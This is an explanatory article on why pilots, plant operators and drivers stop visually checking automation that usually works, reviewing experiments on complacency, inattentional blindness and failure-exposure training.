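# Interventions to restore people's visual monitoring of automated systems

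## Why do people stop looking at automation that works?

Pilots, plant operators and drivers tend to look less and less at equipment that almost always works, and they then miss the occasion when it fails. Designers and regulators try to restore this visual monitoring by changing training, working methods, displays or vehicles. The subject is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the evidence comes from aviation and, since cars began to steer themselves, from driving.

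Automation usually keeps the person but changes their job. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes a general move from doing tasks to supervising them. It repeats the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that an automated system leaves its operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over.

An autopilot can hold an airliner at a chosen altitude for hours while the pilots check altitude, speed and the autopilot's mode. On December 29, 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami was busy with a landing-gear light when the autopilot stopped holding altitude. The crew did not notice the slow descent or act on the altitude alert, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) lists it among accidents in which the crew missed a critical event.

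The matching case on the road is a car with partial driving automation. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it controls both, and the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching under certain conditions but must resume control when the car issues a take-over request. Level 4 cars need no human backup within set limits of place or weather, and Level 5 cars need none anywhere. A Level 2 car may keep its lane and its distance for an entire trip, which leaves the driver little to do physically, but the driver must still watch the road as closely as without automation. *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps onto the road. If the car does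 not respond safely, the driver has to.

### How people decide when to look

The eye sees fine detail only near the point of gaze, so a person with several things to watch must look from one to another. Researchers use the term visual sampling for looking at a display or scene from time to time to learn its current state. They often measure it by counting glances. A glance is the whole time the eyes stay within one area, such as a dial or the road ahead. It may contain several fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second.

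In the 1960s the American researcher John Senders studied how often people need to look at a dial to monitor it. He used a theorem from signal processing: a signal can be reconstructed from separate readings only if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. An ideal observer would therefore look at a dial 2W times a second, where W is the pointer's bandwidth, the number of times a second the fastest component of its movement repeats. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Their glances per second rose with bandwidth in nearly a straight line, 0.05 + 2.44W, not far from the predicted 2W. With six dials, two of them very slow, the line flattened to 0.18 + 0.61W, so the fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest but received only about 2.4 times as many glances.

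*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and the results closely resembled the original ones. The study also recorded the state of each pointer at the moment the eyes moved, which Senders could not do. Whether a student looked at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment, as well as on how active the dial was in general. A follow-up, *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023), showed 33 participants only the area around their point of gaze. They no longer spread their looks effectively, apparently because they had been relying on movement in their peripheral vision to guide them.

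Automation that works removes both of the things that guide people's eyes to an instrument. A good autopilot holds the altitude steady, so the altimeter hardly moves. Each look shows the pilot nothing new, and no movement at the edge of sight draws the eye back. Some failures look the same at first. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1968 simulator study in which the autopilot either stopped working or began to drift slowly. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which it stopped working, but only 5 of the 216 in which it drifted.

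### The experiment of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people miss its failures. The experiment used three tasks from NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer simulation of flight tasks. Participants did two of them by hand, keeping a target centered with a joystick and managing the flow of fuel between tanks. An automatic routine did the third, which was to watch a set of gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those.

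Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions with an automated routine that detected malfunctions. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than people with variable reliability. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

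Gawron reports figures for this loss from a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman and other colleagues, on the same combination of tasks. People who watched the engine gauges without automation detected 70% of malfunctions. With automation, they detected less than 40%, and pilots detected less than 60%.

The 1993 study compared steady with changing reliability, and its steady group included people whose automation was steadily poor, so it does not show that people look less as automation becomes more reliable. Later findings on the level of reliability disagree. The 1996 chapter reported that detection fell as reliability rose. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their gaze about equally among the three, and their detection hardly varied with reliability,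 though it got worse under high workload. Perhaps people who see all three displays at once do not learn which one fails most. Participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, as one would expect if a silent failure gives people nothing to look at.

The evidence for workload is more consistent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They linked it to two errors people make with imperfect decision aids. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, and a commission error is following the automation's wrong advice. They argued that attention plays a part in both.

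People can also monitor poorly when monitoring is their only task. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, described by Eisma, people only watched a clock-like dial for rare signals, and their performance dropped markedly after ten minutes. Controlling a system by hand has had mixed effects on how well people detect its failures. Gawron describes a 1977 study in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no visibility, and the only failures they missed were on the axis they were flying by hand. In other experiments, which used a simpler tracking task, people who controlled the system detected its failures faster than people who only watched. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps when it supplies useful cues and leaves people enough attention to use them. That seems right, and it would explain why the busy pilots did badly.

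Complacency need not be an attitude, such as misplaced trust. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model made of simple learning units. The model has no attitudes, but it reproduced the basic complacency effect, along with the influence of variable reliability and task complexity.

### How seldom is too seldom?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have looked more, and that needs a standard. One way to set it is to weigh the cost of looking against the cost of finding a failure late. Suppose each look costs an amount c in neglected work, failures arrive at a rate of λ per second, and every second of delay in noticing one costs d. A person who looks every T seconds pays c/T per second for the looking. A failure then waits T/2 seconds on average, so late detection costs λdT/2 per second. The total is smallest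 when

T = √(2c / λd).

If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks grows tenfold. Someone who only occasionally checks a very reliable system may therefore be checking often enough, even though they will catch some failures late. Complacency is better defined as checking automation too rarely, given how likely it is to fail and how serious a missed failure would be. By that definition, the low detection rates in the MATB experiments do not prove complacency on their own. They also do not show whether a person never looked at the gauges or looked without noticing the failure.

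Driving differs from this formula in two ways. First, the formula treats delay as a harm that grows gradually, but a driver has to respond to a pedestrian in the lane before it is too late. Glancing for an instant every ten seconds might be sensible for a fuel gauge in cruise, but it is reckless in a Level 2 car, because a driver who looks up that rarely will catch, at best, about three in ten of the hazards that leave three seconds to act.

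The second reason is that drivers do not know the failure rate, λ, and have to judge it from their own trips. A run of good trips is weak evidence about rare events. Most people would feel entirely safe long before 300 trips without a failure, but even then the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred trips by the usual 95% standard.

### Four influences on where people look

Christopher Wickens and colleagues drew on the sampling research to develop a model for pilots, which researchers have since applied to drivers. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much a thing stands out from its background. Effort is how far the eyes or head must travel to reach it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks a change there is, and value is how much the information matters, or how bad it would be to miss it. Salience, expectancy and value make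 a person more likely to look, and effort makes them less likely to. The model fits pilots' behavior rather well. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek used it to predict how pilots spread their attention over an automated 747 cockpit, and the predictions correlated with the observed scanning at 0.85.

In these terms, automation that works lowers both the expectancy and the salience of the automated task, while other tasks keep theirs. Value may not have changed, since the driver still knows that the road matters.

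Researchers have long disputed how much importance alone affects where people look. Paul Fitts and colleagues studied 40 pilots during landings and used the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may have looked at whatever moved fastest. Nobody could settle the question from those data, because Fitts had not recorded the instrument readings. If Moray was right, reminding people that monitoring is important should do little.

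There is better evidence for leading people to expect that something unusual will happen. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled 25 studies of pilots in realistic simulators who met unexpected events such as a blocked runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48% of the events that came as a first surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier one. Only detection of events outside the window improved, with the miss rate falling from 50% to 23%. The miss rate for events on the instrument panel stayed at 41%. The improvement outside the window may be somewhat inflated, since many of the first-surprise studies used a display that drew the pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

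Each kind of intervention pulls mainly on one or two of the four:

| Intervention | Influence | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting failures in training | Expectancy | The learner comes to expect that the automation will fail |
| Handing the task back for a while | Expectancy, value | The person needs the display again and sees it change |
| Redesigned displays | Salience, effort | A failure stands out, or lies closer to where the eyes already are |
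| Scan training | Expectancy, value | The learner finds out where changes appear and which ones are costly to miss |
| Attention reminders | Salience | A light, sound or vibration interrupts whatever else the driver is doing |
| Cameras with penalties for looking away | Value | A driver who ignores the alerts loses the use of the system |

This rough sorting shows a weakness in the last two rows. The reminder draws attention to itself but doesn't make the pedestrian more salient. The penalty gives the driver a reason to face the road but doesn't change the driver's belief that the car will deal with whatever is there. SEEV also models only where people look, and people can look at a failure without noticing it.

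A study of any of these interventions therefore has to report two results. The first is whether people's looking changed, which is commonly measured as the share of time the eyes spend on each area. Mumaw and Billman find this measure useful for describing a group of pilots over a period, but it doesn't show when they looked. They suggest also checking whether a fixation followed a particular event. In their example, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switches to a mode called HOLD and stops managing airspeed, and researchers check whether the pilot then looked at the mode display.

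The other result is whether people's failure detection rate or response time changed, and whether they took the right action in time. People can check automation more often without doing better on these measures. In a ship-control experiment that Gawron describes, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often, but the students also took longer to solve the problems.

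## Why can someone look straight at a failure and miss it?

Looking is only the first step in catching a failure. The person must look in time, notice that something is wrong, understand that it calls for action, and act. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a similar sequence for pilots and argue that researchers should find out at which step a pilot's performance broke down.

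If each step depends on the one before, the chance of handling a failure is a product:

P(handled) = P(look in time) × P(notice | look) × P(understand | notice) × P(act | understand)

The bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that someone who has looked also notices. Suppose a driver has a 0.5 chance of looking in time, a 0.6 chance of noticing after looking, and a 0.7 chance of succeeding at the last two steps together. The driver then handles 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 of failures. If an intervention raises the chance of looking to 0.9, the driver handles 0.38 of failures but still mishandles 62%, and would mishandle 58% even with perfect looking.

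The example also assumes that the added looks are as likely to catch a failure as the old ones, which may overstate the intervention's benefit. People who look up unprompted often have a reason to, while someone prompted by a flashing light may look up only to make it stop. If the chance of noticing a failure fell to 0.4 as the chance of looking rose to 0.9, the driver would handle only 25% of failures. If the chance of noticing fell below a third, the driver would handle fewer failures than without the intervention.

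### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while paying attention to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training. More than half of the 20 radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

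Radiologists can miss medically important findings as well as irrelevant ones like the gorilla. Hults and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the last scan. In a study closer to machine monitoring, 40 nursing students cared for a simulated patient who was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid. Twenty-six of them looked at the relevant vital signs for at least a fifth of a second and still did not deal with the problem, though some may have noticed the numbers without knowing what to do.

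Strictly, missing an object counts as inattentional blindness only if the person had no reason to expect it. A driver who knows that the car can fail may instead miss a failure because their attention is divided. Hults and colleagues think these two kinds of miss may have different causes. Standard tests of cognitive ability predict how well people divide their attention, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that they predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. Employers therefore probably can't select people who are better at noticing such objects. Training may help mainly by making the event less unexpected.

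Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, explain these errors as a by-product of ordinary vision. A fixation typically lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 20 items a second, a plausible speed for a simple search, a person can identify only four or five items in that time, even if many more are close enough to the point of gaze to be recognizable. Evidence about each item has to build up to a threshold, and if this takes too long, the person drops the item and moves on. When a target is rare, people require more evidence before they report it, and they give up the search sooner. Afterwards they tend to believe they saw everything.

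People miss failures of reliable automation partly because the failures are rare, and partly because the person supervising often can't say beforehand what a failure will look like. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people searched pictures for particular objects, such as one shoe, and at the same time for any member of a category, such as any fruit. When the particular objects were much more common as targets, people missed the category targets seven times as often. Someone supervising an automated car is also looking for a category, "anything wrong with the way the car is driving", which is much vaguer than fruit.

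People can also miss a target they are actively seeking if they misjudge how hard it will be to see. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, 25 observers looked for a circle among rings with tiny gaps and missed it 37% of the time. On the 33rd trial the gaps became much larger, which should have made the circle obvious, but 36% of the observers still missed it. Once they knew about the easier displays, they missed it only 5% of the time.

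How often people look at a target without recognizing it depends heavily on the task, and *Fixated but Failed to See* (Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell, 2026) gives a range of 2% to 34% across studies. In the paper's own experiment, observers searched for easily recognizable objects and could look back at examples of the target whenever they liked. They still failed to recognize the target 26% of the times their eyes reached it, and the estimated rate for gray pictures was 32%. These observers knew what they were looking for, which suggests that the invented 0.6 for noticing is not too pessimistic for someone who doesn't.

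A wrong value can also look normal. Before takeoff, pilots check that the flaps, movable surfaces on the wings, are extended. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as a case where this visual check did not reveal a wrong setting. A pilot who has found the right setting on every earlier flight has good reason to expect it again.

People sometimes keep looking at a display while thinking about something else. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment on this mind wandering in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler occasionally asked 18 pilots what they were thinking as they flew a simulated arrival into New York. Mumaw and Billman report from other work by the pair that pilots' minds sometimes wander during monitoring, but that pilots may prevent this when they expect a short, important period. That helps little with a failure that could come at any point in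 a ten-hour flight. Mind wandering may also change how the brain responds to information. Somon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged intervals of time and then learned how well they had done. The brain's usual electrical response to this feedback was weaker when their minds were wandering.

Some people who seem to miss a failure may have partly seen it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports five experiments with a total of 25,000 people. In the first, participants compared the arms of a cross while an unexpected red line appeared at one side, and 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those people had to guess which side the line had been on, 64% chose correctly, against the 50% expected by chance. Later experiments found that people are cautious about saying they noticed something. So at least some of them had taken in part of what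 they denied seeing. But a faint impression is of little use to a driver unless it leads to action.

### Noticing without acting

The cockpit study that Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published in 2007 tracked where professional pilots looked and what they then did. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), written when the analysis was just beginning, describes the method. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for one hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the type they normally flew, while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The flight included ordinary complications, such as a change of runway. The researchers also artificially changed the labels that show which mode the automation is in, to see whether the pilots would notice.

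In one part of the scenario, the researchers put the airplane into the wrong mode during cruise. It should have been in VNAV PTH, which follows the planned vertical path and starts the descent at the planned point. Instead it was in VNAV ALT, which keeps the airplane level at that point. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it.

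Assuming the four pilots who corrected the mode had all looked at the label, 13 of the 20 pilots looked and four of those 13 corrected it. If the other seven had looked and corrected the mode at the same rate, about two more would have done so, for a total of six. So even if every pilot had looked at the label, about 14 of the 20 would not have corrected the mode.

The eye data don't show why the nine did nothing. They may not have registered which VNAV mode the label showed, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Many of the pilots whose airplane failed to descend were surprised and could not explain it. The study attributes this both to displays that made the automation's state hard to observe and to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes. A clearer label would help pilots see which mode is active, but it might not help those who don't know what that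 mode does.

Mumaw and Billman suggest several ways to separate these possibilities. An evaluator can test noticing by briefly hiding the display and asking for a value that was on it, or test understanding by asking how the airplane will behave in a given mode. They consider the right control action perhaps the best evidence, since it usually means the earlier steps succeeded. They still recommend checking those steps, because a pilot can do the right thing without fully understanding it.

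A person who firmly believes something false can fail to notice even a loud warning. Mumaw and Billman describe several accidents, including the crash of Tatarstan flight 363, in which pilots who had probably lost their sense of the airplane's orientation pushed the nose down until they hit the ground. In some of these accidents, an automatic voice repeated "terrain" for as long as ten seconds while the pilot kept pushing, apparently without taking in the warning.

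A person can understand a situation and still fail to act. A driver may see a stopped truck ahead and know that the car must brake, but wait because they expect the automation to do it. This expectation mismatch may explain why some drivers in experiments have hit an object they were looking at. People have also made commission errors, following the automation's wrong advice even after checking all the information that contradicted it.

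### What drivers notice when the car steers

Drivers using partial automation spend less time looking at the road. But Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, found that these drivers took in more of the roadside billboards they looked at.

Twenty-seven people drove a simulator along a straight highway for about ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, in varying order. On each drive they passed ten billboards showing the logos of well-known brands. Afterwards they took a surprise memory test, where they looked at those 20 logos mixed with 15 new ones and judged whether they had seen each one during the drives.

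| | By hand | With partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Billboards recognized, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Share recognized of those looked at | 51% | just over 70% |
| Share of time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |

With the automation on, people looked at more billboards and were also more likely to remember the ones they had looked at. In the earlier research that Jalal Eddine and colleagues took as their model, drivers talking on a phone were as likely as other drivers to look at the billboards but recognized fewer of them. The automation seems to have freed some attention, which a phone call uses up. People rated the mental demand of driving at about 19 out of 21 by hand and 10 with the automation.

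Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that this interest in billboards makes drivers worse at supervising the car and slower to take over. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether drivers could catch a failure. It does count against the idea that automation dulls drivers' attention to everything, at least within ten minutes, because these drivers still noticed things well enough but spent more of their time on things unrelated to driving.

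### Can people catch a failure without looking at it?

Looking still matters. Mumaw and Billman think people are unlikely to notice something without fixating on it, although peripheral vision sometimes helps. In the VNAV ALT case, the seven pilots who neither looked at the label nor corrected the mode could hardly have read its few small letters with peripheral vision. Research on change blindness, the failure to spot a difference between two alternating pictures, also supports this view. According to *Attention in crisis*, some changes cannot be detected unless the viewer is looking near them.

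Looking and noticing can also be closely linked. In one experiment in *An Investigation of Inattentional Blindness* (2023), which varied the contrast of the objects on the screen, whether people reported an unexpected object closely matched whether they had looked at it. In a task like that, drawing people's eyes to the object might solve most of the problem. The gap between looking and noticing therefore has to be measured for each task, and a figure from radiology is weak evidence about cars.

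The billboard results hint that people can sometimes notice something without looking at it. On both drives, people recognized slightly more billboards than they had looked at, yet failed to recognize many of those they had looked at, so on average they must have recognized about two per drive without a recorded fixation. Guessing explains only part of this, since people correctly rejected 91% of the new logos. Some of the rest may reflect brief looks, because the researchers counted only fixations of at least 150 milliseconds. But people can also recognize a large, familiar logo without looking straight at it.

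Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can also detect a rapidly changing airspeed or altitude with their peripheral vision. The product at the start of this section leaves out peripheral vision and anything a person hears or feels, so it fits best where the only sign of trouble is small, still and silent, like a mode label. A driver looking at a phone may feel the car swerve, but probably won't see that the lane markings ahead have worn away.

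## Does meeting failures in training make people check more?

People often learn to supervise automation by watching it work for hours after an instructor warns them that it can fail. Failure-exposure training adds real or simulated failures to those hours.

Exposing people to failures in training is meant to change what they expect. People learn from a warning only that a failure is possible, but experiencing one also gives them some idea of how often failures occur, what they look like and what happens if nobody catches them. This fits the studies of pilots that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled, in which pilots missed fewer unexpected events once they had already experienced one. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the idea with automated systems, in a series of experiments that measured how much people checked and whether they then caught the failure.

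### A life-support plant in the laboratory

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft breathable. Five subsystems control conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, and normally run by themselves. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with it. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times. Monitoring therefore competes with other work, as it does in the situations where researchers usually find complacency.

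The aid can fail to signal a fault, which may lead to an omission error, or it can raise the alarm but identify the wrong fault, which may lead to a commission error.

The readings that would expose either failure, such as tank levels and flow rates, stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and they disappear after ten seconds. The computer can therefore log each time the operator opens one. Clicks are in one way better evidence of checking than eye movements, because people rarely open a reading by accident. But a click takes more effort than a glance, and people can open a reading without taking it in.

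To score how thoroughly people checked each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings are needed to confirm it. The score is the share of those readings that the person opens between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opens three of four scores 0.75. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The experiments therefore have a standard for how much checking is enough, which most studies of monitoring lack.

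A looser version of the score counts every useful reading, not only the necessary ones, and the choice of version can change the conclusion. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people opened fewer of the useful readings as a session went on but kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. They were growing complacent by the looser score, but by the stricter one they had learned which readings they could skip.

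### People learn to expect the failure they have met

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the first of the Berlin training experiments. Some people practiced with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis, while others only heard that it might. The people who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the plant any more often while the aid was silent. They had learned to doubt its diagnoses, yet they still assumed that it would raise an alarm when something broke.

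Bahner and colleagues then tested missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid reported all ten faults to half of the students. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had caught.

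The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| People who missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| People who missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |

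Students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked about a third more often, and far fewer of them missed the first unreported fault. Both groups had received the warning, so the difference shows the added effect of experience. With about a dozen people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 18% and 80% is too wide to be explained by chance.

None of this carried over to checking the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the useful readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, in nearly equal numbers from each group. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. But there was also little reason to expect one, because every diagnosis the aid gave in training had been correct, so it was reasonable for the students to trust it.

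Researchers who study warning systems distinguish reliance, the habit of taking no precautions because no alarm has sounded, from compliance, the habit of acting because one has. Missed alarms weaken reliance, and false alarms or wrong diagnoses weaken compliance. Researchers still disagree about whether the two are fully independent. Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, in which distrust of one function of a system did spread to others.

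The effect was also narrow in a later experiment. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation whose automatic repair system worked perfectly for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each of the automation's main functions. This is practical for an aid with two functions but much harder for a system such as an automated car, whose designers can't list in advance all the ways it might fail. A driver who has practiced with missing lane markings, for example, may be no better prepared for a stopped truck.

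### Did the extra looking catch the failures?

Bahner and colleagues found that the people who caught the first unreported fault and those who missed it did not differ significantly in how many readings they had been opening beforehand. This gives less support than expected to the idea that the exposed students caught the fault because they were checking more.

The comparison involved only about 20 people, so it may have missed an effect of looking. Alternatively, exposure to failures may have changed how people interpreted the readings. Someone who has seen the alarm fail may suspect a leak when a tank level is slightly below normal, while someone who assumes the alarm will sound would see only a fluctuation.

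Checking was much more clearly linked to catching the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught it had opened 89% of the useful readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. However, students who checked diagnoses carefully did not do better on the unreported faults. In this experiment, thoroughness seems to have been specific to one function of the aid rather than a general trait.

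Even here, a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

### First and second failures

The warned group improved sharply between the tenth fault and the thirteenth. They learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from two in training. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. People who have come to trust a system handle its first failure much worse than later ones. This effect is the main argument for failure-exposure training, which lets the first failure happen where nobody gets hurt.

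Manzey and colleagues tested the effect with wrong diagnoses and a larger group, 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes two opposing processes that they expected. Each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check less, and because checking less usually has no bad consequences, they check even less. A failure lowers trust and makes people check more. They expected a failure to have a stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

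Four groups of 22 students took part. Two groups saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses and the other saw 20, spread over two hours. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis.

Nine of the 44 students who had not met a failure before (20%) followed that last wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (about 5%). Among the students who worked for two hours, those with an early failure had opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. They therefore skipped about a third as many (2.6% compared with 8.0%).

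The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one mattered less than Reichenbach and colleagues had expected. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. If a longer run of successes made people more careless, more students should have followed it after 20. The difference is well within chance, so the experiment does not show that a long run makes people safer either. Most of the increase in carelessness may happen within the first few successes, or two hours may be too short to see the rest.

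Students who met an early failure reported a steep drop in trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. A training department that wants to know whether the effect of an exposure is wearing off should therefore look at what people check, since their opinions of the system may be a poor guide.

These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people's bias towards an aid's advice. Manzey was an author of both papers. The findings are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 44 exposed students still followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 20% to 5% is useful, and the review's wording could discourage an employer from trying training that might help.

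The practical value of this training depends on how long the benefit lasts, and two hours is not long. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work such effects develop over months and years. The experiment with the one-week gap is somewhat encouraging because the type of failure people had trained with still seemed to matter when they came back. However, the differences in trust from training disappeared during the test session, and pilots may go far longer than a week without meeting the failure they trained for.

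Training with frequent failures can also give people a false idea of how often failures happen on the job. The students in the missed-alarm experiment trained with an aid that missed one fault in five, which would be far too unreliable to install in a cockpit. By the formula in the first section, people who believe that failures are a hundred times more common than they are will check ten times as often as is worthwhile. Either they will keep doing so and neglect other work, or they will discover the true rate on the job and the training will wear off. The Berlin tests could not reveal this problem, because failures in the tests were not much rarer than in training.

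### People who checked everything and still followed wrong advice

An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, run before the one on first and second failures, gives the best evidence from this series that checking is not enough. One of four groups of 14 students diagnosed all faults by hand. The other three used versions of the aid that did progressively more of the work, from only naming the fault to carrying out the whole repair once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

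Eleven of the 18 people who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed. More checking could at best have cut the error rate from 43% (18 of 42) to 26% (11 of 42), if training had made the other seven check fully and all seven had then caught the mistake.

When the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis, students who caught the mistake looked at each reading for longer than before. Those who followed the aid spent the same time on each reading as they had when its diagnoses were correct, so they seem to have looked at the readings without really checking them.

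The experiment with 88 students tested this interpretation. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

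Generally poor memory does not explain this, because only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake failed to recall all the readings they had checked. But the students answered the questions after making their decision. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students may have read the value correctly and later misremembered it to fit their choice. It seems more likely that they saw what they expected to see, as in other cases of looking without seeing, but the questionnaire isn't enough to tell which happened.

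It is uncertain whether exposure to failures helps with this kind of error. Only two students who had been exposed to failures made the error at all, so at most two of the five thorough but mistaken students could have met an earlier failure. With numbers this small, that is consistent with either a benefit or no benefit.

The error rates also varied widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues counted 21% of people following the wrong diagnosis in the first training experiment and 75% in the one with missed alarms. Only the first experiment exposed anyone to wrong diagnoses during training, which may explain some of the gap but can't explain all of it. If half the people in the first experiment had met wrong diagnoses in training, and none of them had made the error, the rate among the others would have been 42%, still far below 75%. The comparisons within each experiment are therefore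 more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Planting failures in real work

If the effect of exposure to failures wears off, an employer can keep exposing people to them. Airports have done this for many years with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners, the security officers who inspect the images, press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately tells them whether the item was inserted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it.

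Screeners face a similar difficulty to people monitoring automation, because nearly every bag is harmless and people miss more targets when targets are rare. However, a planted image is not an automation failure, since the screener is not supervising a machine that finds weapons. Planted images make targets less rare, provide regular feedback that the job otherwise hardly offers, and give screeners a reason to care about the next bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

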